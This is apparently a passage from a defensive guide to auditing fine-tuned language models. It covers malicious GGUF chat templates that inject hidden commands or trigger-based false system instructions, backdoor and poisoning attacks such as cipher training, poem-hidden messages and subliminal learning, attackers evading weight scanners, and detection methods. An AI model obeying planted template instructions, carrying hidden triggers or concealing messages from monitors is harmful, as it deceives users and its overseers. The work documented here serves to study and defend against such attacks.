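Qin and colleagues built DITTO to follow how a file uses each function, whereas older scanners mostly check the function's name. They also assembled the test set themselves, and an attacker who knows how DITTO works might evade it, though none of the 92 samples did. Even for attacks like those in the test, DITTO could have a true miss rate of about 3% and still catch all 92. False alarms would still outnumber real finds on a large site. Among the 9,544 recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues counted, DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 67 false alarms, and PickleScan's rate would produce about 2,400.

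Model files in formats other than pickle can also be unsafe to load. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that their developers present as secure. Each flaw let a model file run any code the attacker chose. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library whose files describe the whole model as structured text. The text contained no program, but an attacker could make the loader run one while it rebuilt the model. Safetensors avoids much of this risk by storing only the weights, so the code for the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. In the paper's survey, security wording in the documentation strongly influenced how safe users felt.

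Another approach is to load the model on an isolated machine and monitor what happens. Loading a language model rarely requires opening a network connection or starting another program. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records such actions while a model loads, answers or trains, and flags any that its rules don't allow. It raised no false alarms on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face and caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including four based on a flaw that wasn't yet public. However, the monitor has to be running when the attack happens, and it detects only attacks on the computer, so it would not flag a model that gives customers a fraudulent refund address.

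### Malicious GGUF files on Hugging Face

If the firm wants its assistant to run on laptops in its shops, it may convert the merged model to GGUF. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of descriptive data that includes the chat template, a table of the weight blocks, and the weights, in that order. The format isn't based on pickle, and opening a file normally runs no code from it. The one exception known to JFrog, a security company, is that versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72 could execute Python from a malicious template.

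In July 2025, Pillar Security (2025) warned that a GGUF template could do harm without running any code, by adding hidden instructions to the conversation. It also warned that the template shown on a model's web page could differ from the one in the downloaded file. Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, didn't regard this as a flaw in their products and left it to users to vet models.

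As part of the Malspark project, Düzgün scanned Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found the technique in real attacks. The five malicious models, all in GGUF format, came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows trojan of about 11 MB after the last block of weights, where the programs that run GGUF models never read. The models worked normally, and their templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of commands. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the trojan could steal browser passwords and record the keyboard and webcam. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives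 1,488 and 458 downloads for the two models.

The three timdedid models, with 482 downloads, had no trojan in the file. When the user's message contained a trigger such as "What is", their template inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and was part of an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

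### How far others have confirmed the scan

Most of this account comes from one researcher, and later articles largely repeat it. KIberblick, a German website on AI, checked part of it. It found a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another site for sharing models, and the file's listed SHA-256 hash matched the one in Düzgün's report. This confirms that the file was in circulation, but KIberblick didn't download or analyse the model.

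Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, which also supports the report. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) says the download count had risen from 2,428 to 2,807 by then. The number of infected computers is unknown, since one person may download a file several times and a Mir2k victim also had to run the printed command.

The count of five malicious models may be too low. *Canary*, an anonymous, undated web page, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in a scan of about 185,000 GGUF models. Without a date or a list of the models, readers can't tell whether the two scans overlap or used the same definition of malicious.

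### Which checks catch which part

| Part of the attack | Signature by the uploader | Hash recorded on 24 November | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan after the weights (Mir2k) | Valid | Matches the file from that day | Comparing the file's length with the end of the weights |
| Template changed on 26 November (Mir2k) | Valid if the uploader signs again | Doesn't match the new file | The hash, or reading the template |
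| Template malicious from the start (timdedid) | Valid | Matches | Reading the template |

If Mir2k had signed its models with OMS, every hash, signature and identity check would have passed, because the files were the ones Mir2k had published. Users would only have learned from the signature that they were trusting Mir2k, a new account that had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that didn't exist yet.

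A recorded hash would have revealed the change on 26 November, because GGUF stores the template inside the model file and a new template changes the file's hash. A firm that had pinned the version of 24 November would have kept the clean template and rejected the new file. But its copy would still have contained the trojan, without the line that starts it. Safetensors models keep their template in a separate file, which an attacker can change without affecting the hash of the weights. This is another reason to include every file in the manifest.

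Extra data after the weights are easy to find, because the header gives the position and size of every block:

extra bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last block)

A clean file has at most a few bytes of padding left over. Mir2k's first file had about 12 million, including half a megabyte of filler after the trojan. The filler defeats scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the second file, the trojan was compressed, which hid the usual signs of a Windows program. Faisal reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the files in Düzgün's tests. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and most useful language models are larger. Data can't be hidden this way in a safetensors file, because the loader rejects files with leftover data.

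Reviewers should extract the chat template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one from the model's original maker. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* points out that anyone who reads a template can find conditions that somebody has added to it. The template should only format text, so a rule that looks for "What is" in a customer's message does not belong there.

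Düzgün also published a tool, gguf-radar, that checks the template and the extra bytes and can rebuild the file without them. KIberblick hadn't tested the tool and advises reading its code before using it. The firm has less need of the tool if it makes its own GGUF file from its signed, merged model, because it then knows which template the file should contain and how long the file should be.

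## Testing the tuned model against its base

The firm can now trace the file on its servers back to the approved data and the recorded run. It still has to test the model itself, because if its reviewers missed the supplier's 200 poisoned rows, every hash and log entry will match and the assistant will send some customers to the fraudulent refund page.

To find out what fine-tuning changed, the firm has to put the same requests to both the tuned model and its base. If the tuned model gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests, testing it alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning caused this or the base model already did the same.

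### Asking both models the same questions

The firm needs three groups of requests. Both models should refuse the harmful ones, such as a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog. Borderline requests sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as a question about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. Ordinary requests are the support questions the firm trained the assistant to answer.

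Both models should get the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings, or the comparison will also measure the effects of any differences in them. The tuned model tested should be the merged and compressed file that customers will use.

Suppose the firm tries 400 requests of each kind. Let n be the number of requests in a group, b the number on which only the tuned model shows the behaviour that the firm is counting, and c the number on which only the base model does. The difference between the two rates, with an approximate 95% confidence interval, is

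(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

These invented results show how to read it:

| Requests | What the firm counts | Base | Tuned | b | c | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answers | 2% | 6% | 19 | 3 | 4.0 (1.7 to 6.3) |
| Borderline | Refusals | 10% | 13% | 26 | 14 | 3.0 (−0.1 to 6.1) |
| Ordinary | Correct answers | 62% | 85% | 112 | 20 | 23.0 (17.8 to 28.2) |

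The assistant has learned its job and become less safe. It may also refuse too many borderline requests, but the interval for that rise includes zero, so chance could explain it. With only 100 harmful requests and the same rates of 2% and 6% (b = 5, c = 1), the interval would run from −0.7 to 8.7 points, and the firm couldn't have ruled out chance for the harmful requests either. Asking each of the 100 requests four times wouldn't fix this, because the formula uses the number of requests, not the number of answers.

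A language model usually marks the answers, and it makes mistakes. A person should at least recheck the harmful requests on which the two models differ, which here means reading 22 pairs of answers. The firm should also decide before the test how large a rise it will accept.

This comparison finds general changes in behaviour, such as refusals lost during training on harmless data, but it can easily miss a backdoor. If only a certain product code triggers the refund fraud and none of the 1,200 requests contains that code, the assistant will pass.

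### An AI agent as auditor

An auditor who has the training data can look there for clues and then design tests around them. Egler and colleagues built their auditing agent to work this way. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, and a typical audit took about 20 turns. The agent had six tools:

- viewing single rows of the dataset
- getting a summary of the whole dataset from other models
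- putting a prompt to the original and the tuned model and comparing the answers
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests on the tuned model
- running the same benchmark adapted to a suspected attack, for example with a trigger in front of every request
- writing and running Python, which helps with ciphers

The eight attacks were:

| Attack | What the training rows teach |
|---|---|
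| Obedient persona | To obey completely under a particular system prompt, which later unlocks harmful answers |
| Refuse, then answer | To raise a safety concern and then answer anyway |
| Substitution cipher | To read and write in code |
| Poem cipher | To hide a message in the last word of each line |
| Needle in a haystack | Harmful behaviour, from 1% of the rows in a harmless dataset |
| Insecure code | To write flawed code, which causes misalignment elsewhere |
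| Insecure code with a trigger | The same, but only after a certain string |
| Subliminal learning | To continue number sequences that came from a misaligned model |

The five harmless models had trained on Alpaca's everyday instructions, a similar set called HelpSteer, facts about proteins, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models per set. It scored the risk from 0 to 10, and a job counted as flagged if its score reached a chosen threshold. The table shows the share of attack audits flagged at three false-positive rates:

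| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and querying | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, querying, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, querying, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, querying, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
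| Dataset, querying, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Querying the models without the dataset achieves almost nothing, because the agent doesn't know which cipher or trigger to try. A firm that can only chat with a model hosted by someone else can therefore expect to learn little from this kind of audit. The dataset helps most when the agent can turn what it reads into a test, which the adapted benchmark allows it to do.

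Extra tools also gave the agent more ways to make a harmless model look bad. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Training on Alpaca can also weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues note that a strong auditor can eventually get even a harmless model to misbehave. Some of these alarms would still be useful to the support firm, which wants to know if its model has stopped refusing harmful requests, whether or not anyone intended the change.

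Repeating the audit caught more attacks. In one variant, ten agents with access to the dataset and both models each wrote a report, and another agent read the reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This setup caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, against 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Results also varied with the auditing model. With these tools and a 1% false-positive rate, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. A newer model might catch more, but an attacker can also use a newer model to design the dataset.

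### How often an alarm would be right

When the agent had all the tools, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 attack audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10 removed that false alarm but left only 10 of the 90 detections. If that harmless audit had scored 8, the agent would have had a 56.2% detection rate with no false positives.

One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.03% to 5.4%, at 95% confidence. This range is too narrow because it treats 20 audits of the same model as independent.

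The uncertainty matters most to a company that sells fine-tuning, since nearly all of its customers are honest. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious and the company audits 100,000 jobs. The agent flags about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and, at a 1% false-positive rate, 999 of the 99,900 honest ones:

56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 5%

About 19 in 20 flagged customers would therefore be innocent. If the true false-positive rate were 0.03%, around 65% of the alarms would be correct, but if it were 5.4%, only about 1% would be. The company can use the agent to choose which jobs a person should examine, but it shouldn't block customers automatically on this evidence.

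A pass is weak evidence too. It lowers the chance that a job is malicious from 0.1% to about 0.04%, because the agent misses almost half of the attacks. The real figure depends on which attacks people use. Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks, so a company whose attackers favoured it would catch fewer of them.

### Looking for new content in the answers

Someone who downloads a tuned model without its training data can still compare its answers with those of its base. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to look for poisoning in which the task itself, rather than a trigger phrase, sets off the bad behaviour. For example, the support assistant might recommend a particular repair company whenever a customer asks for a summary of a complaint.

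The method starts with a broad list of tasks, 141 in the paper's tests. The base model begins an answer to each prompt, and both models then read that same text. At every position, the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token:

D = ½ · KL(p_tuned ‖ m) + ½ · KL(p_base ‖ m), with m = ½ · (p_tuned + p_base)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The auditor averages D over all positions and prompts of a task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. For this step, the auditor needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the weights.

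Harmless fine-tuning also changes probabilities, so the audit next examines the text the models generate. Both models answer each prompt from the three tasks several times. A program looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the tuned model's answers, never appear in the base model's and don't just repeat the prompt. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers, the audit reports poisoning.

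Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models from two families. In the main set, each Llama model was trained on 1,000 clean rows and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report few false alarms on clean models and better detection of stronger attacks. The 60% threshold partly explains this difference, because an attacker who plants the repair company's name in a third of the answers stays below it. The method also depends on the list including the poisoned task.

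The test would also report some strings that the support firm intended. The firm's approved data may teach the assistant to end every message with the help centre's address, which would then be frequent in the tuned model's answers and absent from the base model's. Someone therefore has to read the reported strings and check them against the training data. A string that comes only from the supplier's rows deserves a closer look.

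### Searching for hidden triggers

Where a backdoor depends on a trigger phrase, trying every possible phrase is hopeless. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² sequences of five. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by making the model reveal its own training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the piece of its chat template that comes just before a user's message. It collects 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with examples from their poisoned data, including the trigger.
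2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts.
4. It measures how the model reacts and ranks the candidates.

The ranking combines three signals. A trigger tends to make the output nearly certain and very different from the normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, meaning how strongly each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, so the scanner looks for a low value of

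attention score = β · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ / ((N − X) · X)

X is the number of tokens in the candidate, and N is the number in the whole input. The sum runs over every prompt token i and candidate token j. Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from i to j, and β is a fixed weight.

Recovering part of the trigger can be enough for the scanner. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

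According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed reply (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. For backdoors that made the model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect and recommends the scanner as one layer of defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't scan a hosted model.

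The method fails if the model doesn't output its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 free generations was related to the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting and didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so it casts doubt on the first step but doesn't measure the scanner's detection rate.

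Searches for a backdoor can also turn up general jailbreaks, because many odd strings make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests even though nobody planted them. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested six models with planted backdoors and found many of these jailbreaks among the strongest candidates. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor itself.

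If a string that makes the tuned model misbehave also works on the base model, fine-tuning probably didn't plant it. If it works only on the tuned model, it may be a trigger, or the training may have weakened refusals so much that an ordinary jailbreak now succeeds. Trying several unrelated jailbreaks on both models helps distinguish these two possibilities.

Triggers defined by meaning rather than by a specific phrase, such as any message suggesting that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that causes it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

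### Comparing activations and weights

An auditor with both sets of weights can also compare what happens inside the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text to a base model and its tuned version. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations in the middle layer:

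δⱼ = average of (h_tuned,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words that δ most resembled included "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the web text had nothing to do with finance. Adding a multiple of δ to the tuned model's activations made it write text similar to its training data.

To measure how informative this was, they gave the words and sample texts to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 tuned models had learned. After also asking the models five questions, the agent identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the finer details right for only 30% of the models.

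These traces come from narrow training data. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, none of the agents could still reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method is therefore most useful to someone who has downloaded an adapter with a vague description and wants to know what its training data were about. For the support assistant, it would probably reveal that the data were about customer service and cleaning products, which the firm already knows. The supplier's 200 rows, only 1% of the data, may leave no readable trace.

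Comparing the tuned model's weights with the base's requires no test prompts. For an adapter, the difference is the product (α/r)·BA. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses only the tuned model's weights to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. It ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

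Attackers who had prepared for the method reduced its success to zero, while their backdoors still worked every time. But their techniques required control of the training process, which an insider or the publisher of a base model has but a data supplier doesn't.

Scanners like these also need to be tested for false alarms on clean adapters trained exactly like the backdoored ones. Otherwise, a scanner that appears to detect backdoors may only be detecting the adapters' unusual rank or number of training steps. *TokenScanner* (2026), a scanner for adapters of image generators, used 120 such clean adapters per attack setting. It flagged none of them, which puts the true false-positive rate in each setting below about 2.5%.

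### When the base model is already poisoned

No comparison with a base model can reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted, because both models react to the trigger in the same way and the difference is zero. Egler and colleagues explicitly assumed that the original model was harmless. The firm therefore also needs absolute limits, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and should run the trigger scanner on the base model before training.

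A base model that passes a backdoor scan may still have a backdoor that appears after tuning. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. Its backdoor activates only after the victim has adapted the model by prompt learning, a lightweight method of customisation, and only when an image contains the attacker's trigger.

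In one test, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same rate as in a clean model. After adaptation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time, and the model still handled normal images well. Of the six defences tested, Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models as clean, while MNTD detected the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones.

The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the publisher's advice on matching labels. It is a laboratory demonstration, and nobody has recorded it in a deployed system. The support assistant is a language model with a LoRA adapter, so the 99% figure doesn't apply to it. The idea still applies to language models, since *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor. The firm should repeat its scans on the finished model, however carefully it scanned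 the download.

### Planting a known fault

A test that finds nothing may not be working. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, found this out while looking for a programming fault that lets a language model use future tokens. Their test changes the last token of a text and checks whether the model's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same, as they do in a correct model.

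The test could not detect faults in three models from the Falcon-H1 family because, as loaded on the researchers' machine, they gave identical outputs whatever the input. All three passed with a difference of exactly zero in every layer, and the test missed all 24 faults that the researchers then planted in each. On eight other models, the same test found all 192 planted faults and identified the right layer each time.

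Kim and colleagues now accept a clean verdict only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded model. This check is called a positive control. For a backdoor scan, the support firm could run one as follows:

1. Train a second adapter with the same settings on the approved rows plus 100 rows containing a trigger that the firm has invented.
2. Merge and compress it in the same way as the real one.
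3. Use the trigger to confirm that the backdoor works in the finished file.
4. Have someone who doesn't know the trigger run the usual tests on that file, on the same machines and with the same software.

If the tests miss the planted backdoor, a clean result on the real assistant is very weak evidence that it has no backdoor. If the tests find it, they can detect at least one fault of that kind, but measuring their detection rate requires more adapters with planted backdoors. Even if the tests find nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

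Auditors should plant different kinds of faults, because a scanner that finds a fixed reply triggered by a code word may still miss a backdoor triggered by a topic. A copy of the model trained on ten openly harmful rows would be enough to test the comparison of refusal rates, since Qi and colleagues showed how quickly such rows remove refusals.

The tests also have to cover the conditions under which a fault appears. Kim and colleagues first used texts of 48 tokens. With longer texts, they found real faults in two released models, starting at 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H. If the firm tests its assistant only with single questions, it could miss a fault that appears late in a long conversation.

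A control adapter is deliberately malicious and has the same base, size and file names as the real one, so the firm should store it separately and keep its hash off the list of files approved for deployment.

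## Which checks are recommended, required and carried out

Official and industry checklists recommend many of the checks described so far, but the wording is often so loose that almost any firm could comply. EU law will require some of these checks for certain uses from December 2027. Most figures on actual use come from public code and model pages, where even easy checks such as signatures are rare.

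### Five checklists compared

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, lists ten practices for protecting training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies from seven other countries, published broader advice on AI supply chains and updated it in March 2026. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) extends NIST's general guidance on secure programming to AI.

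The other two checklists come from outside government. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists what auditors should look for at a company that trains or fine-tunes models. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* is for staff who download a finished model, so it doesn't cover a firm's own training data or training log.

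The table pairs a requirement that a firm could clearly fail with one that almost any firm could claim to meet.

| Check | Clear requirement | Vague requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | NSA: keep a signed, append-only record of changes to the data. NIST: list the data whose origin is unknown | Australian Cyber Security Centre: use trusted providers "where possible" |
| Harmful examples | Australian Cyber Security Centre: keep outside data on an isolated system until it has passed testing | Cloud Security Alliance: monitor datasets for "unusual patterns". NIST: analyse the data for signs of poisoning |
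| Personal data | Cloud Security Alliance: track the privacy budget ε when using differential privacy | NSA: mask personal data "when possible" |
| Code and packages | University of Oxford: pin the versions of dependencies | Cloud Security Alliance: "assess alignment with security best practices" |
| Training record | Cloud Security Alliance: compare the list of models with the training job logs | Cloud Security Alliance: assess the security of the training infrastructure |
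| Checkpoints and release files | Cloud Security Alliance: compare hashes at least once a year and after every transfer | Cloud Security Alliance: use secure file formats "where applicable" |
| Behaviour | University of Oxford: use a defined test set and save all prompts and results | Australian Cyber Security Centre: check that the model behaves "as expected" |

An auditor can establish whether a hash matches or a test set exists. A requirement to monitor for "unusual patterns" is much harder to fail. The support firm could claim to meet it with a script that only warned about empty rows, even though the script would miss the supplier's 200 poisoned rows.

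The table lists no requirement to reach a minimum detection rate, replay training steps, compare the tuned model with its base, or plant a known fault to see whether the firm's tests find it. A firm could therefore meet every requirement in the middle column without learning how many poisoned rows its scanner misses.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on reproducible builds is the closest thing to a replay. In a reproducible build, a user rebuilds a model from its components and compares checksums. This works for a merge or a format conversion, but for training it works only with the fixed settings that exact replay needs.

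Comparing the list of models with the training job logs is one of the more useful requirements, and it takes little work. If the support firm's team trained twice but registered only the model from the clean run, the logs would contain two runs and the list only one model. The auditor could then ask what happened to the other model.

Some of the guidance contains mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's item on secure file formats is in the guidelines for model providers, but it describes the duties of companies that run services around models. It also contains no steps for an auditor to carry out, only statements such as that checking format documentation "ensures transparency".

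The NSA suggests requiring suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products are free from known compromised data. An honest supplier that hadn't noticed the 200 poisoned rows could sign this certificate. It may help the firm in a later dispute, but it is weak evidence that the data is clean.

The University of Oxford has the clearest rule for stopping. Before approving a model, staff must answer three questions:

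- Can they trace where the model came from and what it was trained on?
- Has it behaved acceptably in tests that reflect real use, including adversarial ones?
- Is there a named owner, a documented version and a review date?

A "no" to any of them pauses the approval. Staff must also discard a file whose hash doesn't match, and must not load a file if a scanner has detected a malicious payload in it, however credible the publisher.

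Oxford recommends ModelScan and PickleScan for this scanning. Both have missed attacks and raised false alarms in tests, so the accompanying advice to prefer safetensors and run the model in a sandbox first is at least as important.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Four of these duties overlap with a fine-tuning audit:

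| Duty | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Article 10) | Manage how staff collect and prepare the data, and examine the data for bias and gaps | How to find poisoned rows, and how many a check may miss |
| Documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Describe the training methods and the origin of the data, and include dated, signed test reports | Whether anyone outside the authorities sees the file |
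| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it records events automatically over its lifetime | Whether to record individual training steps |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Take measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, where appropriate | Which measures are appropriate |

The purposes that Article 12 lists for logging concern risks and monitoring once the system is in operation. A provider could therefore probably meet the logging duty with good records of what the system did for its users, without keeping a hash chain of the training run.

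None of these four duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys.

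Under Article 25, a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. Answering questions about cleaning products is not a high-risk use. If the support firm later used the same assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, even without further training.

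The other route concerns providers of general-purpose models, who must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model counts as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

The support firm is far below this threshold. If a conversation averages 400 tokens, three epochs over 20,000 conversations come to 24 million tokens. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion, since fine-tuning and the original training use roughly the same computation per token. The firm's run is about 1/200,000 of that. A company that passed the threshold would have to document only its modification of the model.

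Therefore, neither set of provider duties applies to most ordinary fine-tuning, unless the firm uses the model for a high-risk purpose. The GDPR already applies, so the support firm needs evidence about the personal data in its 20,000 rows whatever the AI Act's timetable.

### What fine-tuning services say they check

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that it would screen customers' training data with its Moderation API and a system based on GPT-4. Its later documentation described a second check, in which OpenAI tested the finished model in 13 categories of harm. If too many answers in one category failed, OpenAI blocked the model from deployment.

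Microsoft described a similar pair of checks for customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models on its Azure service. It screened the training data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stopped the job if the content exceeded a set severity. After training, it held simulated conversations with the model and allowed deployment only if the model passed.

These descriptions date from 2025 or earlier, so a customer should confirm what the service checks now and whether it still accepts new fine-tuning jobs for the model they plan to use.

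These checks can stop careless attackers, but both could miss attacks like the ciphers that Egler and colleagues tested.

The checks also mainly protect the service and the public from the customer. The support firm also wants to know whether the service trained on the approved rows, for the full three epochs, with the agreed settings. A content filter or safety test can't show this, so the firm would still need a method such as ReplayAudit or AFTUNE.

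### What developers disclose about training

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model. It describes the model and reports safety test results, but typically gives much less detail about training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give details of the dataset's construction, the training method, the hardware or the amount of computation.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) gives more detail, but still describes the training data only by broad category, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic text. Readers can't tell from these categories whether a particular dataset was included, or check its hash.

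According to the same card, an outside research organisation, Apollo Research, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic then continued training and released a later version. Anthropic was unusually open in publishing the advice, but Apollo had tested a different checkpoint from the one customers received. Outside audit reports should therefore identify the tested file by its hash.

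Gensyn showed with OPEN-1B that fuller disclosure is possible. Most commercial developers could not do the same without revealing valuable data or private conversations, but they could give an outside auditor access under a confidentiality agreement and publish a list of what the auditor checked.

### What developers do with flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how developers use models that already carry a public warning. They examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The warnings cover code that runs when a model loads, unsafe operations while it is in use, and backdoors in its structure, but not poisoned training data.

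A search of GitHub for the exact model names found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one open-source project. In total, 5,040 projects contained 21,313 references to these models. Some references are harmless, such as the 976 to the most frequently named model, a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 projects to see how the projects handled the models. Their program followed each model's name through the code and extracted the most common patterns. After removing patterns contained in larger ones, they had 195. None included a hash check or any other verification of the model's origin. When the code tested a condition before loading a model, it checked something else, such as whether a copy was already on the machine.

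They also looked for places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported flaw. They found 554 relevant loading paths, of which 553 met their criteria for vulnerable use. In 48 cases, the code explicitly allowed Python code supplied with the model to run.

The count of 553 may be too high because it includes code that doesn't specify whether to use a safeguard, such as PyTorch's restricted loader. Only some versions of PyTorch use that loader by default, so the safety of the same line of code can depend on which version is installed. The count is also based on code that was read, not run, and a reference to a model doesn't prove that anyone loaded it.

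Some projects may have checked their models even though no checks appear in the mined patterns. The method kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software framework, so it could have missed an unusual project that verified a hash. A company might also verify the file in its deployment system, outside the Python code. The sample covers only users of flagged models, and developers who check models carefully would mostly have chosen other ones, so the results don't measure the share of all developers who check.

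The study is still informative about this group because the warnings were public and many developers used the models anyway. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers fine-tuned 136 flagged models into 419 new ones, 43 of which Protect AI had also flagged. One sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Only four of these had moved to safetensors, and most had not been scanned.

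### How many models carry a signature

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) provides the oldest figure, reporting signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had a repository with any. Signing a commit authenticates a change to a repository, which is different from signing a model's manifest, but it was the method available on the site at the time.

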